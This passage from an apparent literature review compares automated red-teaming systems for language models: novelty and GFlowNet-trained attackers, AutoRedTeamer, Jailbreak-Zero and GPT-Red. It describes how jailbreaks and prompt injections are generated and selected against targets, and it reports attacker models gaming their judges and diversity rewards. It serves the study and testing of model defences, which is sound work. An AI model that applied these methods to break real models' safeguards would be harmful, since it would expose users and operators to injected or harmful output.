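The prompts may have preserved some of the variety. Each one gave the attacker a different example and disguise, and the researchers found that the attacker usually used them. In earlier experiments, they had trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a simple program as the judge. Those attackers wrote simpler attacks and exploited the judge more often. For malware, the program checked only whether the answer contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script. The later version changed both the prompts and the judge, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

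Padmakumar and colleagues' diversity measure may also have missed some narrowing. They compared all the successful attacks on a goal, which were based on different specific examples. Since embeddings mostly reflect the subject, the attacks could have become much more alike in style without changing the score much. Having the trained and untrained models write several attacks from the same prompt, as Tava did, would show whether that happened.

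## Attackers trained to be both successful and varied

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to keep using a kind of attack that works slightly less often than its most successful one. In 2024, three research groups changed the training to encourage variety. One group added a reward for novelty, another trained the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward, and OpenAI assigned the attacker thousands of different goals and rewarded it for varying its approach. Each group also tested an attacker that used only prompting, but none gave that attacker a growing bank of examples like ICER's.

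### A reward for novelty

In curiosity-driven red teaming, an attack earns more if it differs from those that came before it. Hong and colleagues keep the usual score and KL penalty and add three terms, so that training maximises the average of

R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) − λ_B · SelfBLEU(x) − λ_C · sim(x)

The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for text the attacker was unlikely to write. SelfBLEU(x) and sim(x) compare the new attack with all the attacks written so far in training, the first by wording and the second by sentence embeddings. The entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01 and the two novelty terms a weight of 1 each. The published formula sums the similarities over all those earlier attacks, which would soon outweigh everything else. But Hong and colleagues describe the term as having the same range as the judge's score, so they presumably used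 an average.

Suppose the attacker repeats a familiar attack with a score of 0.9, a Self-BLEU of 0.7 and an average similarity of 0.6. Without the KL and entropy terms, its reward is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.4. An unfamiliar attack with a score of 0.5, a Self-BLEU of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.2, so training favours it. But an equally unfamiliar attack that fails completely gets −0.3, which is still more than the repeated success, and this matters when the target resists nearly every attack.

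The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, small even for 2024. In one task, it extended the opening words of film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them with something toxic. In the other, it wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, GPT2-alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly.

Hong and colleagues measured success, and diversity among the successful attacks, at many toxicity thresholds. This is more informative than using a single threshold, because an attacker can produce varied attacks that draw mildly toxic replies but repetitive ones that draw very toxic replies. Both measures are needed. Against GPT2-alpaca, for example, plain reinforcement learning produced attacks that looked diverse by embedding distance, but few of them drew replies that scored above even the lower thresholds.

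On the film reviews, the curiosity attacker succeeded about as often as the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and its attacks were the most diverse by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance. On the instruction tasks, it beat every baseline on both success and diversity at all thresholds. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring more widely helped the attacker find weaknesses it would otherwise have missed.

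The baselines included Perez and colleagues' stochastic few-shot generation. For this baseline, the attacker was the same small GPT-2, prompted with two examples at a time from a pool. Hong and colleagues plot its results as a curve and give no numbers. It was also a weak test of prompting, because small models gain much less than large ones from examples in a prompt, and the attacker's own successful attacks were never added to the pool.

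Simpler ways to add variety were less effective. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, increased diversity but not to the level of the curiosity attacker. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved embedding distance and left Self-BLEU unchanged. The novelty terms have an advantage over both methods because they depend on what the attacker has already written, whereas a very random attacker can still repeat the same few attacks.

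Hong and colleagues also tried their attacker on Llama 2 7B, which had extensive safety training, and found 196 prompts that drew replies their classifier labeled toxic. But at least three of the four examples in their main results are confused refusals. In one, the model refuses to discuss playing college football on the grounds that it isn't a real activity. The researchers contrast the 196 prompts with a small trial in which 16 people wrote 100 prompts, none of which succeeded. If the attacker wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction experiments, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce no successes 61% of the time, so the trial can't show that people are worse than the attacker at finding such prompts.

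### When the history gets long

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, point out that the similarity term has less effect as training goes on. It averages over every earlier attack, so the latest one hardly changes it. Suppose the attacker finds an unusual prompt whose average similarity to the history is 0.1, and then writes it again. With nine earlier attacks, the average for the repeat is (9 × 0.1 + 1) / 10 = 0.19. With 9,999 earlier attacks, it is 0.1001, and the attacker could write the same prompt about 1,250 times before the average reached 0.2. In general, one repeat can lower the reward by at most 2 / (t + 1), where t is the number of earlier attacks.

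DiveR-CT compares each new attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once an attack has been repeated 16 times, those neighbours are all copies of it, so its novelty reward is close to the minimum however long the history is.

It also stops rewarding the attacker for raising the judge's confidence. The attacker has to keep its average toxicity score above a threshold. During training, the weight on that score rises if the average drops below the threshold and falls if the average is comfortably above it, so that the novelty terms count for more. Perez and colleagues' reward, by contrast, kept growing as the score approached 1.

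The table gives results against GPT2-alpaca, which also served as the attacker's starting model. Both diversity measures cover only successful attacks, and higher values mean more diversity.

| Attacker | Success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
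| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |

These results strongly support novelty rewards, and they come from a group that was trying to improve on them. Curiosity lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points and raised the mean distance more than tenfold. DiveR-CT's further gain is much smaller, and on embedding distance it is within the variation between runs.

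The experiments also suggest that this weakening matters less than the mathematics implies. When Zhao and colleagues put the full history back into DiveR-CT and changed nothing else, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while 1 − Self-BLEU fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The embedding measure was bound to favour the full history, because averaging over all of it directly rewards a high mean distance.

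The zero-shot attacker's successful attacks were nearly identical in meaning, although prompting is usually assumed to give variety. Only one attack in a thousand worked, so the successes may all have relied on the same chance wording. Zhao and colleagues did not test few-shot prompting.

A fixed balance between success and novelty causes more serious problems when the target model is harder to attack. The curiosity attacker's success rate with default weights dropped sharply on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two such models, because the attacker gave up success to stay diverse. DiveR-CT prevents this by increasing the weight on success until the average score meets the threshold.

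### Sampling in proportion to reward

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who attacked BlenderBot with word swaps.) Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains the attacker to maximize its average reward.

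Suppose only three attacks are possible, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The rewards add up to 2.7, so a GFlowNet should write the first attack 1.0 / 2.7 = 37% of the time, the second 33% and the third 30%. Its average reward is then 0.91. An attacker that maximises its average reward will write only the first attack. This raises the average only slightly, to 1.0, and the developer misses the other two failures.

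Training reduces the quantity

(log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])²

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing attack x, R(x) is the attack's reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. The quantity is zero when p(x) = R(x) / Z. If the attacker in the example wrote the first attack 60% of the time, Z · p / R would be 2.7 × 0.6 / 1.0 = 1.62. Training would then make that attack less likely, even though it is the best one available.

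Lee and colleagues compute the reward by raising the judge's score to the power 1/β, with β = 0.1, and multiplying the result by the text's probability under a reference model, which penalises gibberish. If the judge scored three equally natural attacks 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the tenth powers would be 1.00, 0.35 and 0.11, and the attacker would write them 69%, 24% and 7% of the time. A smaller β therefore makes the attacks much less varied, while a larger one makes the attacker produce more weak attacks.

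This attacker also has something like a bank, a store of earlier attacks. For each training example, it either writes a new attack or takes one from the store, with equal probability. A kind of attack that it has stopped writing can therefore still influence its weights.

### Retraining on the collected attacks

Sampling in proportion to reward worked well on targets with little safety training, but only 11.6% of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Few attacks on a model with more safety training earn any reward, and the results depend heavily on β. So Lee and colleagues added a second stage, in which they collected the first-stage attacks that scored above 0.7 and read naturally enough, reset the attacker to its initial weights, and fine-tuned it to imitate those attacks.

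The second stage gives every attack in the collection equal weight, whether it scored 0.75 or 0.99, so the attacker is not trained to concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. This raised the success rate on Gemma 2B to 85.2%. The second stage also took much less time than the first, about two hours compared with almost 42 when the target was Llama 2 7B. The final attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time on that target, with a mean embedding distance of 0.68.

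The second stage resembles the supervised fine-tuning that Perez and colleagues tried in 2022. The main difference is that Perez and colleagues used whatever examples an untrained attacker found, while Lee and colleagues used the results of a long search. That search has to find attacks that are both varied and successful. When Lee and colleagues tried to collect attacks on Llama 2 7B with a curiosity attacker instead, its attacks had a mean distance of 0.85, higher than the GFlowNet's, but none of them worked, so none qualified.

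That result seems to contradict the 196 successes Hong and colleagues reported on the same target. The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference, since Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, which is less likely to misclassify odd refusals. When they used a simpler hate-speech classifier as the judge, their attacker learned to write prompts that Llama 2 plainly refused, yet the classifier scored those refusals between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same replies at 0.02 or less.

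To test transfer, Lee and colleagues took attackers trained against Gemma 2B and tried their attacks on ten other models. The table shows results for four of those models. The prompted attacker is GPT-2 with five examples in its prompt, drawn from two public collections of harmful requests.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 1.1 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, five examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
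| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 77.2% | 66.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning settled on almost a single prompt. That prompt worked nearly every time on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, but never on the other nine models. A varied set of attacks is more likely to include one that works on a new target.

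The prompted attacker did better than its reputation suggests. It came second on nine of the ten new models, ahead of plain reinforcement learning, curiosity and the first-stage GFlowNet. Its attacks had never been adapted to Gemma 2B, so this was not strictly transfer, and it succeeded more often on five of the new models than on Gemma. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on the same collections by a wide margin, whereas fine-tuning had done slightly better in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Some of its success may come from GPT-2 copying parts of the human-written requests.

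Lee and colleagues call the prompted attacks diverse but ineffective, which is fair compared with an attacker that succeeds 85% of the time. But the examples in those prompts were fixed, and nobody had first tested them on the target. FLIRT's attacker did much better when its seed examples already worked, and it could add its own successful attacks to the list.

Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet depends on initial fine-tuning, which Lee and colleagues did with 3,003 harmful prompts from the same two collections. Zhao and colleagues argue that sampling in proportion to reward gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack far from those it has already learned. Novelty rewards do provide that incentive, but they did not work against Gemma 2B and Llama 2.

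### Thousands of goals

Beutel and colleagues get most of their variety by having a language model write many different goals before training starts. They then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. Few-shot prompting suits goal writing because the goals only have to differ from each other, not work as attacks.

For prompt injection, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a couple of sample goals and asked for 200 more at a time, such as getting the target to include a certain link or answer an irrelevant question. This produced 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. For jailbreaks, they had a model turn requests from a public dataset of human red teaming into 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals.

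Each goal has its own test of success. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the reward is a language model's estimate of the probability that the target's answer does so. Prompt injection needs goal-specific tests because no general classifier could judge whether an attack succeeded, since mentioning exercise is correct if the user asked about fitness but a failure if the user asked about train times. For jailbreaks, the reward is the average of this probability and the harmfulness score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general content filter.

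The attacker also sees a simple example attack for its goal, usually a plain statement of the request, and gets a higher reward if its first attempt is fairly similar to that example, as measured by embeddings. Because the examples all differ, this reward keeps attacks for different goals from becoming alike. In a jailbreak experiment comparing the rewards, with one run per version, it increased diversity more than the goal-specific success test did.

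### A reward for changing style

Different goals don't guarantee different tactics. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker would wrap quite different requests in the same satirical newspaper column. To discourage this, they had it make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, it learns whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and it writes the next attack with all the previous ones in view. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

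1 − (similarity to the closest earlier attempt)

Using the closest attempt avoids the averaging problem that Zhao and colleagues describe, because a single copy reduces this term to zero. The history is also never longer than one series of attempts.

For the full version, the researchers remove the goal from the embeddings before comparing them. If embeddings had only three numbers, with the first two reflecting the goal and the third the style, two attacks with different goals and the same style might be (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.36. Setting the first two numbers to zero raises it to 1. Real embeddings don't separate goal and style so neatly, so the researchers use the example attacks in each training batch to estimate which directions reflect the goals, then subtract the part of each embedding that lies along those directions.

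They multiply the success and diversity rewards, while Hong and colleagues add them. An attack with a success score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.1 earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. An attack that fails completely earns nothing, however new it is. This removes the incentive that seems to have ruined the curiosity attacker on well-defended targets.

### Success and variety against GPT-4 Turbo

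The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. At test time, every attacker made ten attempts at each goal, and the table averages over all ten. Overall diversity is computed from ordinary embeddings, and style diversity from embeddings with the goal removed.

| Attacker | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak overall diversity | Jailbreak style diversity |
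|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one example | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | – | – | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With several attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| With several attempts and style reward | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On jailbreaks, the full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its style diversity was nearly ten times as high. It also beat curiosity on both measures, although curiosity's average success rate of 69% is unreliable because its three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 42 points). The history problem is unlikely to explain curiosity's poor results here, because Beutel and colleagues' version compared each attack only with the last ten batches.

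The benefit of several attempts is less clear for prompt injection. Style diversity was 0.56 without multiple attempts, 0.50 with them, and 0.62 with the style reward added. The first two figures each had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The jailbreak success rates also count any answer that the Moderation API flags, whether or not it does what the assigned goal asked for. When Beutel and colleagues checked answers against the goal, the success rate was 15% for the simplest of the three new attackers, the one with goal-specific rewards, and 3% for the two more elaborate ones, which made several attempts. Getting an answer flagged was easier than meeting the goal, so the attackers mostly ignored the goal. The injection figures don't have this problem, because the reward measured only whether the attack met its goal.

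### Diverse but weak?

Beutel and colleagues base their method on the premise that few-shot prompting produces varied attacks that seldom work. Their prompted attacker fits this description, but its prompt contained only one fixed example per goal, an attack that usually failed. Much of the variety came from the list of goals. In one series of injection attempts, the first attack copied the example almost word for word, and the tenth only shortened it.

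Like the trained attackers, it received its earlier attempts at the same goal and whether they had worked. But its average success rate was 1%, which gives 0.1 successes per goal over ten attempts, so on about nine in ten jailbreak goals it had no successes to draw on. It also started afresh with each new goal. It must have had around 65 successes across all 654 goals, and a shared bank could have supplied these as examples for the other goals.

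The experiment therefore shows that one untested example isn't enough, but not how a prompted attacker would do with a feedback loop that reuses its successful attacks. FLIRT, which Beutel and colleagues cite for their premise, had the opposite results in 2023, with a high success rate and a lot of repetition under its scoring rule. Its success rate would have been far lower against GPT-4 Turbo, a much harder target, but none of these three studies tested this.

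### Gaming the diversity reward

An attacker rewarded for diversity can raise its diversity score without finding new kinds of attack. Beutel and colleagues found that theirs could do this by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long attacks, but this didn't fully solve the problem. In one series of attempts at a harmless test goal, the style-rewarded attacker's tenth attack was essentially its first with a meaningless phrase added. Beutel and colleagues also report that the curiosity attacker's prompts look fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity scores. The examples in *DiveR-CT* suggest how this happens. Several of the curiosity attacker's prompts there make the same kind of insinuation about different ethnic or religious groups, and some join words with hyphens into long nonsense compounds.

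A stronger attacker may be better at gaming a diversity score. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used reinforcement learning to train attackers for prompt injection. *AutoPI* cites their work as evidence that surface edits can game distances based on embeddings or tokens, and notes that their attacker tended to settle on one pattern. An attacker with a high diversity score may therefore have the same narrow set of tactics as one trained on success alone, and the developer would no longer be able to tell from the score.

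Diversity rewards can also destabilize training. When Padmakumar and colleagues added one to their general-purpose attacker's training in 2026, some runs produced attacks that were more diverse and more successful on new kinds of goal, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

One response is to reward new strategies instead of new text. *Learning to Attack and Defend* recommends this after finding that its entropy bonus changed little beyond surface details. In October 2026, Song and colleagues used one reward for strategies that the rest of the group rarely uses and another for varied content. If a group of successful attacks included three fictional framings and one translation request, the translation request would earn more than the others. According to *AutoPI*, Google also rewards the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques, not new wordings.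 However, a model or rule has to decide which strategy each attack uses, and the attacker may learn to exploit its mistakes too.

*AutoPI* does not use the reward. It prompts an untrained attacker to write one injection for each of 132 types in a published list, then to rework those that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the 34 broader techniques on that list. None of the other attackers compared, two of which were trained, exceeded 65%. Part of that lead comes from using the same list to guide the search and measure the result. One of the trained attackers still had the highest success rate at equal cost.

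## Systems that combine prompting, stored attacks and training

AutoPI worked from a list of attack types that other researchers had published. AutoRedTeamer (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends its own list by searching recent research papers for attack methods and writing code to run them. It relies entirely on prompting, without training the attacker. FLIRT and ICER store attacks for the attacker to imitate, while AutoRedTeamer mainly stores a record of how well each method has worked and on which requests. Jailbreak-Zero and GPT-Red, both from 2026, do train the attacker, which makes it possible to examine what training adds to prompting and stored attacks.

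### A record of methods

AutoRedTeamer starts with four kinds of attack that people designed: PAIR, which refines a prompt over several tries; ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as pictures made of typed characters; a set of human-written jailbreaks; and the Pliny prompt, a very effective jailbreak named after its author's pseudonym.

To add methods, a language model searches jailbreaking papers from the past year and scores them for novelty and reported success. It then proposes attacks based on the highest-scoring papers, sometimes combining ideas from several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code. If a new attack succeeds less than 30% of the time on part of HarmBench, the system reworks it. This process added eight methods in the main experiments. The final test also used HarmBench requests, so its success rates may be slightly too high if the two sets of requests overlap.

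A language model chooses an attack method for each forbidden request. Its prompt includes similar earlier requests, the methods that worked on them, and each method's success rate, cost and number of uses. The model can apply several methods in turn, so the prompt also includes what it has already tried on the current request. It uses in-context learning to choose the method rather than to word the attack. ICER and GPTFuzzer use a formula to divide attempts between proven and neglected options, but here the model decides.

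The record raised the system's success rate against GPT-4o from 43% to 69% of requests. PAIR alone reached 53%, so without the record, using PAIR every time would have worked better. When the system chose methods at random, it succeeded on 12% of requests, fewer than either ArtPrompt or the Pliny prompt alone, perhaps because badly matched methods interfere with each other.

The record of past results added 26 percentage points, far more than ICER gained from ranking its exemplars. Attack methods probably differ more in strength than ICER's exemplars do, which would make such a record more useful.

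On Llama 3.1 70B, choosing a method for each request may not have raised the success rate once the search had found a good combination. Zhou and colleagues tested the ten best combinations separately, and the Pliny prompt combined with ArtPrompt succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 82% for the full system, which chooses a method for each request. A developer who wanted only a high success rate could use that pair for every request, but would learn little about the target's other weaknesses.

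The new methods seem to help, but the evidence is weaker. On the same target, the success rate was 75% with only the human-designed attacks, 78% with only the new ones and 82% with both. With 240 requests, the gap between 75% and 78% is about seven requests and could easily be due to chance. The new methods also rely heavily on human work, since many come from published research.

### Cost and diversity

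The table gives success rates on HarmBench, with the average number of language-model calls per request in brackets. The last column shows how many calls each system needs before it can start testing.

| System | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Setup calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) | 60,000 |
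| PAIR | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) | – |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% (4) | 16% (4) | 71% (4) | 0% (4) | 6,000 |

Zhou and colleagues report a 46% reduction in computation, which matches the difference in calls made on Llama (14 for AutoRedTeamer and 26 for PAIR). But AutoRedTeamer took almost three times as long as PAIR (4 hours 25 minutes against 1 hour 36 minutes). They also state that their system had the highest success rate with the least computation on every target, although AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o and equally well on Mixtral.

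Once AutoDAN-Turbo has built its collection of strategies, it also needs fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer on three of the four targets. On Llama it saves six calls per request, so it would take about 10,000 requests to make up for the calls used to build the collection. For a test of a few hundred requests, AutoRedTeamer needs far fewer calls in total.

AutoRedTeamer can also start from the name of a risk and write its own requests. Zhou and colleagues compared this mode with AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated tests covering 314 risk categories. Against Llama 3 8B, AutoRedTeamer's tests succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench's. The comparison favours AutoRedTeamer because it revises its tests after seeing the target's answers, while AIR-Bench's prompts are fixed.

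Zhou and colleagues also conclude that their tests are as diverse as the human-made ones, but their evidence is a plot of embeddings from three of 43 broader categories. AutoRedTeamer's points spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's and more widely than PAIR's. Without a diversity score, it is hard to tell how close the match is. The plot also can't show whether the system used a wide range of tactics.

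### Jailbreak-Zero: many samples, no examples

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts with no attack examples. The attacker, Google's Gemma 3 27B, receives only a description of the forbidden behaviour and some general instructions. It reasons about how to get past the target's safeguards and then writes an attack. The system draws many independent samples instead of refining one attack over several tries.

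On HarmBench, the attacker writes 1,000 attacks for each request. Sending them all to a commercial model would be slow and expensive, so the system first tries them on two small open models, called surrogates. Each surrogate answers each attack five times, and the attack's score is the number of harmful answers out of ten. The system then sends the 30 highest-scoring attacks to the real target, and the request counts as a success if any of them works.

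This succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the system's best-known results, and they come from sampling and selection alone, with no training. They also depend on having 30 tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, about 10% per try would be enough to reach 96%.

Human review supports the result on GPT-4o. Two people reviewed 475 answers that the judge had flagged and agreed that 389 (82%) were harmful. All 199 requests that the judge had counted as successes had at least one answer that the reviewers confirmed as harmful. These 199 successes out of 200 requests match the 99.5% rate on GPT-4o, so the review may not have covered Claude.

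Jailbreak-Zero's success rate depended far more on the attacker model than on its instructions. Replacing Gemma with the older Vicuna 13B lowered the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 96.0% to 30.5%, while using PAIR's instructions with Gemma left it almost unchanged at 96.5%. Sampling also beat refinement when every method used Gemma and made the same number of attacker queries. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92.0% of requests, compared with 28.0% for PAIR and 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. But the query count leaves out the surrogate models, which give ten answers for every attack Jailbreak-Zero writes.

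Newer targets were harder to attack. The same method succeeded on 70.5% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.0% against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and 14.0% against GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

### What training adds to sampling

Hu and colleagues measure the effect of training in a different test. They give the attacker one of 14 broad policies, such as a ban on helping with violent crime, and let it choose what to ask for, whereas Beutel and colleagues generated specific goals before training an attacker to achieve them. Hu and colleagues' attacker writes 20,000 attacks per policy. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each attack five times, and the attack succeeds only if the judge flags all five answers.

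The test has three measures besides the success rate:

- *Coverage* is the share of policies on which more than 10% of attacks succeed, after removing attacks with very similar wording.
- *Diversity* is the average number of topics per policy. The system groups the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful attacks and counts each group, and each attack that fits no group, as one topic.
- *Fidelity* measures how closely the attacks resemble text from real users. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. A model trained on real users' prompts calculates the perplexity of those prompts and of the attacks, and fidelity is the first divided by the second. A score of 0.5 means that the attacks have about twice the perplexity of real prompts.

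These aims can conflict. An attacker can succeed more often by repeating its best approach, which lowers diversity, or by using phrases that few real users would write, which lowers fidelity.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Sampling, with instructions to change topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
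| Sampling, steered towards real users' language | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on varied and natural successes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

In the second row, the attacker's prompt for half of the samples includes an earlier successful attack and an instruction to write about something else, which is the opposite of how FLIRT uses stored attacks. This method added about 29 topics but lowered the success rate by nearly five percentage points. The system in the third row mixes the attacker's word probabilities with those of a small model trained on real users' prompts. Fidelity rose slightly, but the success rate fell by 40%.

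Training then uses the stored attacks as data. In the January version, Hu and colleagues describe direct preference optimisation, which Cao and colleagues also used, although the introduction mentions reinforcement learning. In each training pair, the preferred attack drew five harmful answers and the other drew three or fewer. The attacker doesn't write and test new attacks during this training, so it learns only from the earlier sampling.

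Training on successes raised the success rate by 35 percentage points and slightly reduced the number of topics and fidelity. The choice of stored attacks affected variety much more than training did. For the fifth row, Hu and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs per policy and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar successes until 2,000 pairs were left. Compared with training on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, this nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by only 3.7 points. By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues had found that training amplified the repetition in their few-shot data.

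The attacker in the last row also trained on pairs of successful attacks in which the preferred one read more like a real user's prompt. It beat plain sampling on all four measures. Hu and colleagues call this Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse, but their results don't rule out an attacker that does better on every measure.

The topic count may exaggerate how much variety training added over sampling. A policy with few successful attacks can cover only a few topics, so a higher success rate can raise the count even if the attacks are no more varied. This matters less when comparing the trained attackers, because their success rates are similar. Like embedding distance, the count is also a poor guide to tactics.

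When Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on the nine policies that sampling had covered, its success rate also rose on the five that weren't in the training data. With more than 3,000 pairs per policy, however, the attacker began to do worse on those five, probably because it had learned tactics too specific to the nine.

In another experiment, the target was repeatedly trained to refuse successful attacks. After two rounds, sampling's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7%. A trained attacker was retrained against the updated target each time. Its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and it still found more than 300 topics per policy. An attacker therefore needs fresh examples as the target changes, and sampling can supply them as long as some attacks still work.

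### GPT-Red: learning during an attack and between attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. The attacker starts as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each exercise it receives a goal, such as stealing private data, and can usually edit only one thing the target will read, such as a web page or a file. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack succeeds within the rules, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

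GPT-Red still learns from examples in its prompt. During an exercise, it can try a draft attack on the target, see what the target does and revise the draft. All its earlier attempts from that exercise stay in its prompt and serve as a small, temporary bank. Training then changes the attacker's weights so that successful behaviour carries over to later exercises.

OpenAI tested this kind of revision with an untrained attacker. For the same number of queries to the target, revising drafts in sequence succeeded more often than making independent attempts. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, but they compared methods by the number of attacker queries and used surrogates to select the best samples. Sampling may work better when many samples can be tested on a similar open model, and revision may work better when only the real target can provide useful feedback.

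Access to the target also explains part of GPT-Red's lead over human testers, which was 84% to 13% against GPT-5.1. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

Training seems to help most with difficult tasks. In a test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red could both use what they learned from one task in the next. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

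There is much less evidence on diversity. OpenAI's researchers looked through the attacks and found them highly varied, even when GPT-Red attacked the same scenario repeatedly. They also found that attackers trained against fixed targets were more likely to repeat themselves. But the paper gives no diversity score, and its test with nine targets shows that the attacker adapts to different targets without showing whether it finds many ways to attack each one.

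A developer can also influence the style of GPT-Red's attacks by putting a few examples in its prompt. Stored attacks could therefore help steer a trained attacker towards methods it rarely uses, although OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

### Using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. For one test, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

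The results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks in the user's own messages. On difficult held-out tests of indirect injections, which are hidden in material the model reads, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These tests included the stronger half of the attacks and task types absent from the training data.

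GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition dataset that OpenAI had used to compare GPT-Red with people. This is useful evidence because the attacks came from a different source, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and did not revise them against it. When GPT-Red could write new attacks for similar scenarios and revise them against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

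GPT-5.6 may still have become better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting attackers in general. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 resisted nearly all the attacks from earlier searches, but a new search still found attacks that worked. GPT-Red can revise its attacks, so OpenAI's test is harder than one that replays old attacks. A stronger test would use a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6.

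### What each system needs

| System | Human input | Access to weights | Main computing cost | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | Four kinds of attack and published research | None | 82 model calls for setup, then 9 to 16 per request | Part of those calls |
| Jailbreak-Zero, sampling | A description of each request | None for the target; open models as surrogates | 1,000 attacks and 10,000 surrogate answers per request | Up to 30 per request |
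| Jailbreak-Zero, training | Policy descriptions | The attacker's | Sampling, then training a 27-billion-parameter model | 100,000 answers per policy |
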